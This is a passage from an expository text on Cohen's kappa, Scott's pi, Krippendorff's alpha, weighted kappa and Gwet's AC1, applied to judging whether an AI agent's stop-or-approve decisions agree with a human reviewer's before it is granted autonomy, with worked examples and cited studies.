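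Luck still shifts the result of a single trial slightly. If random-stop hit 6 of the human's stops instead of the expected 4, its kappa would be 0.01. An agent that stopped 200 cases but none of the human's would get −0.02. On a lopsided stream, a kappa just below zero can therefore mean that the agent missed every case the human stopped.

The zero matters for an autonomy gate because it gives every stream the same floor. On raw agreement, always-approve scores 98% on one stream and 74% on another, so someone has to work out the floor each time. An agent also cannot raise its expected kappa by changing how often it stops. The correction also fixes the human benchmark, which always-approve could beat on raw agreement. The two reviewers who each err on 3% of cases have a kappa of 0.37 with each other, while always-approve scores 0 with either of them.

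A kappa reliably above 0 shows that the agent responds to something connected with the human's decision, though it may be a crude cue. Suppose a clerk refuses 90 of 100 large refunds and 10 of 100 small ones. An agent that refuses every large refund and approves every small one agrees with the clerk on 180 of the 200 cases. Chance agreement is 0.5, so its kappa is 0.8. Within each group, however, its kappa is 0 because it gives every case the same answer. Anyone who pools different kinds of work into one kappa should also calculate it for each kind.

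### An objection to the independence assumption

Gwet objects that the product of the marginals is a probability of agreement only if the judges decide independently. If they don't, he argues, the product has no particular meaning and may give unpredictable results. He also cites Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, who considered statistical independence only slightly related to how people code data.

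The objection is right if Cohen's phrase about removing chance agreement is read literally. A p_e of 94.16% does not mean that the cautious agent guessed on 94.16% of the cases, or on any of them. It may have read every case and approved most of them for good reasons. The four counts cannot be used to distinguish sound agreements from lucky ones.

But p_e can also be read more modestly as the expected agreement of an imaginary agent that stops as often as the real one but ignores the cases. This reading assumes nothing about how the real agent decides, and it is all the proof above needs. Kappa then measures how far the real agent has moved from this trivial policy towards perfect agreement, but doesn't estimate how much of its agreement came from skill.

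### What the single figure hides

The lenient agent has the higher kappa, 0.492 against 0.486, even though it misses 120 of the human's 200 stops and the cautious agent misses 50. Its kappa is higher because it makes fewer needless stops, 40 against 250.

Replacing the lenient agent with the cautious one prevents 70 missed stops but adds 210 needless ones. The two agents have nearly equal kappas, so choosing between them by kappa treats one missed stop as about as bad as three needless ones. Nobody chose that ratio; it follows from how rarely the human stops a case. If the human stopped half the cases, the two errors would count equally. An organization that would accept ten needless stops to prevent one missed stop should prefer the cautious agent, regardless of the kappas.

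Kappa also doesn't depend on which judge is the human. Exchanging b and c leaves it unchanged, so if a and d are the same, an agent that misses 120 stops and makes 40 needless ones gets the same kappa as one that misses 40 and makes 120 needless ones. This symmetry suits two clinicians of equal standing, the kind of comparison Cohen had in mind, but is less suitable for testing an agent against a human, because the two errors then have different consequences. Publishing the four counts beside kappa takes one line and lets readers weight the errors themselves.

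### Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha

Two older and newer relatives of kappa differ from it only in p_e. William Scott proposed pi in 1955 for content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, set its chance term beside Cohen's. Cohen's lets each judge have a separate stop rate, while Scott's assumes that both share a single rate, estimated by the average of the two. Writing s for that average,

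p_e for pi = s² + (1 − s)²

Pi's expected agreement is larger than kappa's p_e by half the square of the difference between the two stop rates. Pi is therefore never higher than kappa, and the two are equal when both judges stop equally often. For the cautious agent, whose stop rate is two points above the human's, expected agreement rises by 0.0002, so pi is 0.485 and kappa is 0.486. The lenient agent scores 0.492 on both, and always-approve scores 0 on kappa and −0.01 on pi.

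The choice between kappa and Scott's pi matters when the two judges' stop rates are far apart. An agent that stopped all 10,000 cases would have a kappa of 0 and a pi of −0.96. In Anthropic's study of planted dangerous commands, testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and an automated check blocked 89%. The published counts give a kappa of 0.02 and a pi of −0.53. The kappa is close to 0 because the testers' decisions had almost no relation to the check's. Pi is much lower because Scott's formula calculates chance agreement as if both judges blocked at the same rate. That gives an expected agreement of about half, but the testers and the check agreed on less than a quarter of the commands.

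A trivial policy has an expected pi of 0 or below, so a clearly positive pi rules out trivial policies, as a positive kappa does. Pi is the better choice if the agent is meant to be interchangeable with the human, because a different stop rate is then a fault in itself. Kappa is fairer if the agent is meant to stop more often than people do, as a cautious agent might be.

Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same as pi when two judges have each decided every case. Imagine putting all 2n decisions, the human's and the agent's, into one urn and drawing two. For pi, p_e is the chance that they match if the first goes back into the urn before the second draw. For alpha, the first stays out. The result is

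alpha = pi + (1 − pi) / 2n

With 20 cases, a pi of 0.5 corresponds to an alpha of 0.5125, and with 10,000 cases the two differ by less than 0.0001. Researchers mostly choose alpha because it can handle more than two judges, cases that some judges skipped, and answers on a numerical scale. A test that puts a model on a panel with several people can therefore use it.

### More than two actions

Kappa extends to any number of actions, with p_e as the sum of the agent's rate times the human's rate for each action. Plain kappa treats all disagreements equally, as Cohen noted when he introduced a weighted version in 1968. If a person would have approved a request, for example, an agent that asks for more information is closer to that decision than one that refuses.

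Suppose a person approves 80 of 100 requests, asks about 10 and refuses 10. Two agents have the same totals, and each differs from the person on 10 requests. The borderline agent asks about five requests the person approved and approves five the person asked about. The reversing agent refuses five requests the person approved and approves five the person refused.

| Pair of answers | Borderline agent | Reversing agent | Expected by chance | Weight |
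|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 90 | 90 | 66 | 0 |
| Approve and ask | 10 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Ask and refuse | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Approve and refuse | 0 | 10 | 16 | 2 |

Plain kappa compares 10 disagreements with an expected 34, so both agents get 1 − 10/34, or 0.71. Weighted kappa multiplies each disagreement by its weight before making the same comparison. The expected weighted total is 16 + 2 + 32 = 50. The borderline agent's total is 10, for a kappa of 0.80, and the reversing agent's is 20, for a kappa of 0.60.

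The weights here are linear, so each step along the scale adds the same amount. Another common choice squares the number of steps, so a disagreement between approve and refuse counts 4. The agents would then score 0.88 and 0.51, and the gap between them would nearly double without any change in their decisions. Whoever runs the trial should therefore fix the weights before seeing the results.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well language models judge scientific claims, reports linearly weighted kappa alongside plain kappa where verdicts have an order, because plain kappa penalizes a verdict one step off as heavily as an opposite one. Some actions don't fit such an order. Passing a case to a colleague, for example, is not obviously halfway between approving and refusing, so its weight has to come from a judgement about consequences. When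 there are only two actions and both errors have the same weight, weighted kappa equals plain kappa.

### When both judges always give the same answer

Kappa becomes 0/0 when the human and the agent both approve every case in a trial, and programs and authors handle this differently. Chen and colleagues record it as 0, to match the program they used.

Kappa is also sometimes called undefined when it has a value. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 AI papers and checked the labels with a second model. One check covered only the 254 papers that the main model had labelled as focused on race, and the second model agreed on 245 of them. Silva and Oduro call kappa undefined for this set because the main model's labels are all the same by design. But the second model's labels vary, so kappa is defined, and it is exactly 0 because p_o and p_e are both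 245/254. They were still right to leave kappa out and report the 96% agreement, since kappa would have been 0 however many papers the second model had rejected.

The convention for recording an undefined kappa can affect whether an agent passes a gate. Suppose an agent has a kappa of 0.6 on each of nine kinds of task, and on a tenth kind neither it nor the human stopped anything. Counting the tenth as 0 gives an average of 0.54, and leaving it out gives 0.6. A 0 also suggests that the agent did no better than a trivial policy, when the trial gave it no chance to do better. "Undefined" is more accurate, and it should prompt the people running the trial to find cases of that kind that a person would stop.

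Trials that barely avoid the problem are hardly more informative. If the human stops one of 500 cases and the agent approves the other 499, kappa is 1 if the agent also stops that one case and 0 if it doesn't.

### The Landis and Koch labels

Readers who meet a kappa of 0.49 usually want to know whether it is good. Many papers answer with a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

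| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording for one example, in which two neurologists had sorted patients in Winnipeg and New Orleans by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch call the scale's divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offer them as benchmarks for discussing that example. They don't derive the cut-offs from data or theory, or consider the consequences of disagreements. Later authors have often made stronger claims for the scale. Honda and Ohyama, for instance, write that Landis and Koch recommended it as a guideline for practitioners.

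The labels are too coarse for this decision. The cautious and lenient agents are both "moderate", though one misses more than twice as many stops as the other. Two raters in a worked example of Gwet's are also "moderate", with a kappa of 0.51, though they agreed on only 75 of 100 cases. They can share the label because kappa depends on the stop rate as well as on the number of errors. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a statistics teaching text, also gives the Landis and Koch scale, but says that what counts as good agreement depends on the purpose of the assessment.

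### Kappa in a current study of model judges

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) used kappa to test whether language models could replace people in checking how safely chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis. Two people each judged 64 responses against seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the response validated a delusion, for a total of 448 judgments per person. They then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus. Three models judged the same responses, and the researchers compared each model's judgments with the consensus. They preferred kappa to the F1 score because they expected "no" to dominate the models' answers.

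| Compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two people with each other | 0.80 |
| Gemini with the consensus | 0.75 |
| Majority vote of the three models with the consensus | 0.74 |
| Qwen with the consensus | 0.68 |
| Kimi with the consensus | 0.56 |

The kappa of 0.80 between the two people lies on the border between two labels, and the paper calls it "almost perfect" in one place and "substantial" in others. It is also an imperfect benchmark for the models, because it measures agreement between two individuals who each made mistakes, while the models were compared with a consensus from which discussion had removed some of those mistakes. A closer comparison would score each person against a standard that the person had not helped set.

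The pooled figures also combine seven criteria. If people answered "yes" often on one criterion and rarely on another, a model could get part of its kappa by basing its answers only on which criterion it was given, like the agent that looked only at the size of a refund. Reese and colleagues also give kappa for each criterion, which removes this advantage. The majority vote's pooled kappa is 0.74, but its kappa for individual criteria ranges from 0.97, on whether the response failed to suggest professional help, to 0.34, on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion.

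## Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

The cautious agent agrees with the human on 97% of cases, but its kappa is only 0.486. In 1990 the medical researchers Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described two ways in which kappa seems counterintuitive. Statisticians still disagree about whether these are faults in kappa.

### The two paradoxes

In the first paradox, two pairs of raters agree equally often but have very different kappas. Feinstein and Cicchetti, as quoted in *QADI as a New Method and Alternative to Kappa for Accuracy Assessment*, attributed this to the chance correction, which can turn high agreement into a low kappa when p_e is large. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, illustrate this with two invented sets of 100 cases:

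| | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Raw agreement | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Lopsided | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 78% | 0.32 |

Each pair of raters disagreed on 15 cases. Independent raters with the same marginals would have disagreed on about 50 cases in the balanced set but only 22 in the lopsided one, so 15 disagreements is a much worse result in the lopsided set. Kappa can even be negative when agreement is high. In another example, both raters say yes to the same 90 cases, and each says no to five cases that the other says yes to. They agree on 90% of cases, but kappa is −0.05.

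In the second paradox, kappa is higher when the raters' marginals differ than when they match. It has two forms, and Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables show both:

| | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters favour yes | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 0.13 |
| A favours yes, B favours no | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 0.26 |
| Identical marginals | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
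| Different marginals | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 90% | 0.74 |

In the second row, rater A says yes 60 times and rater B only 30 times. They appear to apply different standards, but their kappa is twice that of the pair in the first row.

*On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* proves that, for any fixed raw agreement below 100%, kappa is lowest when both raters favour the same answer, higher when at least one of them uses both answers equally, and highest when they favour opposite answers. This is because p_e is above one half in the first case, exactly one half in the second and below one half in the third. According to the paper, raters rarely favour opposite answers in practice, because researchers use experts or train their observers. This assumption is less safe when one rater is a machine. In Anthropic's study of planted commands, the testers approved most of the commands and the automated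 check blocked most of them, so p_e was only 22%.

### The prevalence and bias indices

In 1993 Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed two indices that separate these effects. In the letters of the agreement table, they are

PI = (a − d)/n

BI = (c − b)/n

The prevalence index, PI, is 0 when the two judges agree on as many stops as approvals. It approaches −1 when they approve nearly everything and 1 when they stop nearly everything. The bias index, BI, is the agent's stop rate minus the human's. Chance agreement depends only on the squares of the two indices:

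p_e = (1 + PI² − BI²) / 2

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives

κ = 1 − 2(1 − p_o) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

At a given raw agreement, a larger prevalence index (in either direction) shrinks the denominator and lowers kappa, which produces the first paradox. A larger bias index enlarges the denominator and raises kappa, which produces the second. In the lopsided set above, PI is 0.75 and BI is 0.05, so the denominator is 0.44, compared with almost 1 in the balanced set.

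Because the indices are squared, a mild imbalance has little effect on kappa. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching page from the University at Buffalo, holds raw agreement at 90% and varies how the agreed cases divide between yes and no. Kappa is 0.80 when they divide evenly and 0.76 when one answer is 2.6 times as common as the other. But kappa falls to 0.44 in Shankar and Bangdiwala's table, which also has 90% agreement, with 85 agreed yeses and 5 agreed noes.

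For the cautious agent, the prevalence index is −0.94 and the bias index is 0.02. If both were 0, its 97% agreement would give a kappa of 0.94 instead of 0.486. Prevalence accounts for nearly all of this difference, since setting only the bias index to 0 would change kappa to 0.485.

The second paradox looks less strange on a stream like this one. Suppose two more agents each disagree with the human on 300 of the 10,000 cases. One stops 200 cases, as many as the human, but the human stopped only 50 of them. The other stops 500 cases, including all 200 that the human stopped. Both have 97% raw agreement, but the agent with the matching stop rate has a kappa of 0.23 and the other has 0.56. When the human's decisions and the number of disagreements are fixed, an agent that stops more cases must make more needless stops and miss fewer of the human's stops. The agent that stops 500 cases has the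 higher kappa because it stops every case the human stopped.

### Two raters who are right 95% of the time

To judge whether kappa is unfairly low for good raters, we need to know how good the raters are. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) uses a model that assumes each rater is equally accurate on cases that should be stopped and cases that should be approved, and that raters make their errors independently.

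With only two actions, the raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each has accuracy α,

p_o = α² + (1 − α)²

The stop rate doesn't appear in this formula. Two raters who are each 95% accurate agree on 90.5% of cases on every stream. Their kappa, however, does depend on q, the share of cases that deserve stopping. For raters of equal accuracy, Gwet's result reduces to

κ = (2α − 1)² q(1 − q) / [(2α − 1)² q(1 − q) + α(1 − α)]

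Two raters who are each 95% accurate have a kappa of 0.81 when half the cases deserve stopping, but only 0.25 when 2% do. They disagree on 950 out of 10,000 cases either way. Kappa falls because the number of disagreements expected by chance drops from 5,000 to about 1,268. On the Landis and Koch scale, their agreement would go from "almost perfect" to "fair".

The formula can also be solved for the accuracy that each rater needs to reach a given kappa:

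| Share of cases that deserve stopping | Kappa of two 95% accurate raters | Accuracy each needs for a kappa of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 | 94.7% |
| 10% | 0.61 | 97.9% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 99.98% |

The raters can each make about 53 errors per 1,000 cases and still reach a kappa of 0.80 when half the cases should be stopped, but only about 5 per 1,000 when 2% should be.

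How hard it is to meet a fixed kappa threshold therefore depends on the share of cases in the stream that deserve stopping. Suppose an autonomy gate requires a kappa of 0.60, and the agent and the human reviewer are both 95% accurate. The agent passes if 10% of cases deserve stopping but fails if 5% do, because its kappa is then only 0.45. If only 2% do, its kappa is 0.25, the same as for two raters who are each 75% accurate on a balanced stream. An agent's kappa can also fall without any change in the agent, for example when the company installs a filter that removes most bad cases before the agent sees them.

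The human's errors can also lower kappa. If 2% of cases should be stopped and the human is right 95% of the time, an agent that makes no mistakes has a kappa of only 0.41 when compared with that person. It would fail a threshold of 0.60, though an agent that copied the person's mistakes could pass.

Gwet assumed for simplicity that raters are equally accurate on good and bad cases, and acknowledges that without this assumption even raw agreement depends on prevalence. The assumption lowers kappa sharply when most cases are good, because the raters wrongly stop 5% of the good ones. If they still caught 95% of the bad cases but wrongly stopped only 0.5% of the good ones, their kappa at 2% prevalence would be 0.75 instead of 0.25. If they instead caught 99.5% of the bad cases but still wrongly stopped 5% of the good ones, kappa would rise only to 0.27. When bad cases are rare, kappa depends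 mostly on how often the raters wrongly stop good ones.

### Is the drop a fault?

Critics say kappa misrepresents good raters. In Gwet's example, two raters judge whether each of 125 people has a trait. Both say yes to 118 people, one rater alone says yes to 5, the other alone says yes to 2, and they never both say no. They agree 94.4% of the time, but Scott's pi is −0.03 and kappa is −0.02. Gwet calls such a result the opposite of what intuition suggests, and argues that both coefficients estimate chance agreement badly when a trait is very rare or very common. In the accuracy model, kappa falls towards 0 as stops become rarer, unless the raters never err.

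*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compares kappa and similar coefficients on a million two-by-two tables and traces the problem to kappa's algebra. When nearly all cases are in cell d, the product ad in the numerator stays fairly small, but d appears in both products in the denominator and makes them large. On this view, kappa then underestimates agreement. In *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (2013), De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues side with clinicians who distrust kappa. A clinician can learn from raw agreement, but not from kappa, how often a colleague would give the same answer. Gwet proposed a new coefficient, AC1, which stays high when one answer dominates.

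Defenders of kappa reply that high agreement is less impressive when one answer dominates, and that a good statistic should reflect this. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that if two raters each say yes to 90% of cases, they must agree on at least 80% of them. 80% agreement is then the worst possible result, though it would be respectable if each rater said yes half the time. In the running example, two judges who each stop 2% of cases must agree on at least 96%, and the random-stop agent's 96.1% is only 0.1 percentage points above that minimum.

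Vach and Gerke think that researchers have exaggerated kappa's problems, and that any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence as well as on the agreement rate. They cite a 2005 paper by Werner Vach, who wrote in its title that kappa's dependence on prevalence "does not matter". *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* takes up that paper's argument that kappa is meant to show how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on the marginals, so kappa must too, and this is no reason to discard it.

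The statistician Helena Kraemer interpreted this dependence more favorably in 1979. In her model, each case has its own probability that a randomly chosen observation of it will be "stop". Kraemer defines kappa as the variance of these probabilities across cases, divided by the largest variance they could have with the same average stop rate. Kappa is then a reliability coefficient that measures how much of the variation in decisions comes from real differences between cases rather than noise.

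Gwet's formula for equally accurate raters is the same fraction. The term (2α − 1)² q(1 − q) is the variance between cases, and α(1 − α) is the noise. As bad cases become rarer, the cases become more alike, so the variance between them shrinks while the noise stays the same. Similarly, bathroom scales that are accurate to within half a kilogram can rank adults by weight quite well, but not newborn babies. Kraemer and colleagues wrote in 2002 that it is hard to make any measure reliable when the subjects are all very alike. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023) contrasts this passage with Gwet's view.

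When half the cases deserve stopping and one of the 95% accurate raters stops a case, the other also stops it 90.5% of the time. When 2% deserve stopping, this happens only 30% of the time, and 72% of each rater's stops are mistakes. The kappa of 0.25 in the second case correctly indicates that these raters are unreliable for finding the bad cases. Low kappa also matters in research. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, published in 1988, relates kappa to how much misclassification weakens the apparent link between a disease and its causes.

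For an autonomy gate, the defenders of kappa have the better argument. The agent will act on this stream, so an organization needs to know how well it picks out the cases there that a person would stop. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) studies how AI systems from different providers fail when they recommend products. The providers agreed 95.1% of the time, but chance agreement was 93.0%, and kappa was 0.29. The study calls kappa a "more honest" guide to the strength of the agreement than the raw percentage. The critics are still right that a low kappa doesn't prove that the raters are careless, and that kappas from streams with different stop rates are not comparable.

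Some tables, such as Gwet's of 125 people, give little support to either side. The raters gave seven "no" answers between them, never to the same person. Independent raters with those marginals would be expected to both answer "no" for only 0.08 people, so the lack of overlap is hardly evidence of anything. The study had too few people without the trait to tell whether the raters were excellent or useless at recognizing them.

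### Finding the cause of a low kappa

A low kappa can have several causes, and they call for different responses. The four counts are enough to tell most of them apart. In these invented trials, three agents have almost the same kappa for different reasons, and the random-stop agent scores 0:

| Trial | a (both stop) | b (missed) | c (needless) | d (both approve) | a expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
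| Few stops | 1 | 3 | 2 | 494 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Random-stop | 4 | 196 | 196 | 9,604 | 4 | 0 |
| Strict | 195 | 5 | 905 | 8,895 | 22 | 0.28 |
| Error-prone | 205 | 475 | 475 | 8,845 | 46 | 0.25 |

It helps to first count the cases that the human stopped, a + b. The few-stops trial has only four. If the agent had stopped one more of them, its kappa would have been 0.50, and if it had stopped none of them, about 0. We can learn almost nothing about the agent from a kappa this unstable, even though the trial has 500 cases. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that kappa typically has a large standard error when one class dominates.

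In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored AI models on a list of attributes. On one attribute, they agreed on 13 of 14 models but had a kappa of 0, which can happen only if one rater gave all 14 the same score. On another, they agreed on all 14, and the study again reports 0, although kappa is undefined when every score is identical. The study prefers AC1 here because it reflects the high agreement. But no coefficient can show whether the raters would recognize a model that deserved a different score, because the sample contained at most one such model.

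The remedy is to collect more cases that people stop. Deliberately adding such cases to a trial is quicker, but it changes the stop rate and therefore kappa. For two raters who are each 95% accurate, kappa would be 0.25 on a stream with 2% stops but 0.81 on a balanced test set drawn from that stream. Erdmann and colleagues count non-random sampling among the common errors in agreement studies because it can substantially bias the result. A test with added stops can show whether an agent recognizes bad cases, but its kappa doesn't describe agreement on the live stream.

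If there are enough stops, the next step is to compare a with the number expected by chance, (a + b)(a + c)/n. Both are 4 for the random-stop agent, so its decisions are unrelated to the human's, and it needs better information or a better method. A count clearly below the expected number gives a negative kappa and suggests that the two judges are looking for different things. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports that ratings of the summaries' form matched exactly 78.6% of the time, but kappa was −0.11. The study attributes this to the kappa paradox, and one mark did dominate. But a negative kappa also means that the ratings matched slightly less often than independent ratings with the same marginals would have. For another measure in the study, whose values were well spread out, kappa was 0.91.

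Next, compare b with c. If they are far apart, the agent and the human have different stop rates, and this alone limits kappa. The strict agent stops 1,100 cases and the human stops 200, so at least 900 disagreements are unavoidable. The highest kappa possible with those totals is

1 − 900/1,256 = 0.283

and the agent has 0.275. It catches nearly everything the human catches but applies a much lower bar for stopping. If it produces a risk score, raising the cut-off may be all it needs. An organization that wants extra caution might even leave it alone. Cohen suggested dividing kappa by its maximum to allow for such differences, but this would give the strict agent 0.97 and hide 905 needless stops. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* also finds that the adjustment seems to make kappa a worse estimator.

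The error-prone agent has enough stops, a stop rate that matches the human's, and more than four times as many shared stops as chance would produce. Its problem is false alarms. The human shared only 205 of its 680 stops, so needless stops outnumber shared ones by more than two to one. The usual remedy is to make the agent more accurate on ordinary cases, because even a small error rate there produces more stops than the bad cases do. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement separately for each decision, which makes this pattern easy to see.

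Before changing the agent, though, someone should check whether the agent or the human raised the false alarms. The error-prone trial comes from the accuracy model, in which the human makes as many mistakes as the agent. If a faultless agent replaced this one, c would fall from 475 to 10, but b would stay high, at 490. A large b can mean that the agent misses bad cases or that the human stops good ones, and the table alone cannot show which. Adjudicating a sample of both kinds of disagreement can show who was wrong.

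Several causes can lower kappa at once. The cautious agent shares 150 stops with the human, against 8 expected by chance, so the overlap is clearly not just chance. But the agent stops twice as many cases as the human, which limits its kappa to at most 0.66. Its kappa falls further, to 0.49, because it missed 50 of the human's stops and stopped 50 good cases instead.

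## Gwet's AC1 and other coefficients designed to avoid the paradox

Kappa falls on one-sided streams because its chance agreement, p_e, approaches 1 as one action dominates. Several statisticians have kept the formula (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e) but replaced p_e with a quantity that never exceeds one half. The best known of these coefficients is Gwet's AC1, which some researchers now report when people rate the output of AI systems. These coefficients stay high when agreement is high, so on the invented stream they also stay high for an agent that always approves.

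### Setting chance agreement in advance

The simplest replacement ignores the marginals. Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed a coefficient called S in 1954. For K possible actions, they set p_e to 1/K, as if uninformative judges picked each action equally often. With two actions, p_e is one half and

S = (p_o − 1/2) / (1/2) = 2p_o − 1

Other researchers reached the same formula under other names. The examples in Xie's *Agree or Disagree?* include Holley and Guilford's G-index (1964) and Brennan and Prediger's coefficient (1981).

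Byrt, Bishop and Carlin reached the same result in a different way in 1993 with the "prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa", or PABAK. They replaced a and d with their average, did the same with b and c, and computed an ordinary kappa from the new table. For the cautious agent, the new table has 4,850 shared stops, 4,850 shared approvals and 150 errors of each kind, so PABAK is 0.94. In effect, PABAK scores the agent as if the human stopped half the cases.

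With two actions, S ranks the agents in the same order as raw agreement, because it only rescales raw agreement. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) report in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* that critics have objected to S for this reason, saying that it makes no adjustment for chance.

S also depends on how many actions the judges could choose from. Two judges who agree on 90% of cases have an S of 0.80 if they choose between two actions and 0.87 if they choose among four, even if they never use the other two. A company could therefore raise its agent's score by adding actions that neither judge uses.

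### How Gwet derives AC1

Gwet wanted p_e to reflect how often raters actually guess. The derivation has four steps:

1. On each case, a rater either knows the answer and gives it correctly, or doesn't know and guesses. An agreement counts as chance agreement if at least one of the two raters guessed. So p_e is the probability that somebody guessed, times the probability that the raters agree when somebody has.
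2. A guess is like the toss of a fair coin, so it matches the other rater's answer half the time.
3. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from π, the mean of their two stop rates. (This is the average written s in the formula for Scott's pi.) If a stop counts as 1 and an approval as 0, a decision has variance π(1 − π). The largest possible value is 1/4, when π is one half, which is where raters who guessed on every case would end up. Gwet takes the ratio of the two, 4π(1 − π), as the guessing rate.
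4. Multiplying the guessing rate by one half gives

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

The human stops 2% of cases and the cautious agent 4%, so π is 0.03. The estimated guessing rate is 11.6% and p_e is 0.058, compared with 0.942 for kappa. AC1 is

(0.97 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582) = 0.968

With K actions, a guess matches one time in K, and the formula becomes

p_e = [π₁(1 − π₁) + … + π_K(1 − π_K)] / (K − 1)

where π_k is the average share of cases to which the two raters give action k. AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, works through an example in which two clinicians sorted 100 patients with back pain into three syndromes. They agreed on 65. The average shares were 0.65, 0.195 and 0.155, which gives a p_e of 0.258 and an AC1 of 0.53. Kappa was 0.32.

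AC2 is the weighted version, for actions that have an order. It gives partial credit for near misses and adjusts p_e to match:

p_e = T × [π₁(1 − π₁) + … + π_K(1 − π_K)] / [K(K − 1)]

where T is the sum of all K² weights. Earlier, two agents each differed from a person on 10 of 100 requests, one by a single step on the scale from approve to ask to refuse, and the other by two steps. If a difference of one step earns half credit, their AC2 values are 0.93 and 0.86. Their weighted kappas were 0.80 and 0.60.

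Gwet illustrates AC1 with an example in which two raters judged whether 125 people had a trait. Both raters said yes for 118 people, they never both said no, and kappa is −0.02. The mean rate of "no" answers is 2.8%, so p_e is 0.054 and AC1 is 0.94, close to the raw agreement of 94.4%. Gwet considers this more sensible than the kappa value.

However, a third rater who said yes to all 125 people without examining them would have an AC1 of 0.96 with one of the original raters and 0.98 with the other, both higher than the 0.94 the original raters have with each other.

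### Whether the assumptions fit an agent

Gwet starts from the reasonable premise that only some agreements are due to chance. For example, a clinician who recognizes 95 healthy patients out of 100 has not guessed every time. AgreeStat distinguishes textbook cases, which raters classify with little or no error, from hard cases, on which they may guess. The hard cases can differ from rater to rater. Kappa does not make this distinction.

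AC1 can overstate agreement when a rater ignores the cases. The chapter counts a rating as a guess, or "nondeterministic," if it has no apparent connection with the subject's characteristics. By that definition, always-approve guesses on all 10,000 cases, and all 9,800 of its agreements with the human are chance agreements. AC1 is supposed to estimate the rate of agreement among the cases that remain after chance agreements are removed. Only the 200 disagreements would remain here, so the true value is 0. The formula gives 0.980 because it estimates the guessing rate at 4% instead of 100%.

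The estimate fails because always-approve doesn't pick each answer with equal probability. Grove and colleagues suggested in 1981 that raters in doubt might instead favour the answers they usually give. AgreeStat rejects this, arguing that a rater who thinks one category is more likely should choose it, and is then no longer rating at random. This defines "random" but doesn't show what people or agents do when they are unsure, and approving is the obvious default if 98% of cases deserve approval.

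Suppose an agent and a human each understand only half the cases, independently, and approve whenever they are unsure. If 2% of cases should be stopped, they both stop 50 of the 10,000 cases, each stops another 50 that the other approves, and they agree on 99%. At least one of them was unsure on 75% of the cases, but the formula again gives a guessing rate of 4%, and AC1 is 0.990.

With fair coins, estimating the guessing rate from the stop rate does make sense when stops are rare. Half of all guesses would be stops, so two raters who guess equally often, with a mean stop rate of π, can each have guessed on at most a share 2π of the cases. The probability that at least one of them guessed is then at most

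1 − (1 − 2π)² = 4π(1 − π)

which is Gwet's estimate. It is the highest guessing rate that the stop rate allows, and it is exact if no case deserved stopping and every stop was a wrong guess. Without the coins, the limit disappears, since an agent can guess on every case and never stop one.

AgreeStat also argues intuitively that if raters put every subject in the same category, "the raters must know what they are doing". That may be a fair assumption about two experienced clinicians. But an autonomy gate exists because nobody yet knows whether the agent is competent, so the gate can't use a coefficient based on assuming that it is.

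### AC1 on the invented stream and the tornado forecasts

| | Raw agreement | S | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-approve | 98.0% | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0 |
| Random-stop | 96.1% | 0.922 | 0.959 | 0 |
| Cautious | 97.0% | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.486 |
| Lenient | 98.4% | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.492 |
| Never forecasting a tornado | 98.2% | 0.964 | 0.981 | 0 |
| Finley's forecasts | 96.6% | 0.932 | 0.964 | 0.355 |

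AC1 ranks the four agents in the same order as raw agreement does. It again scores always-approve above the cautious agent, and never forecasting a tornado above Sergeant Finley's forecasts.

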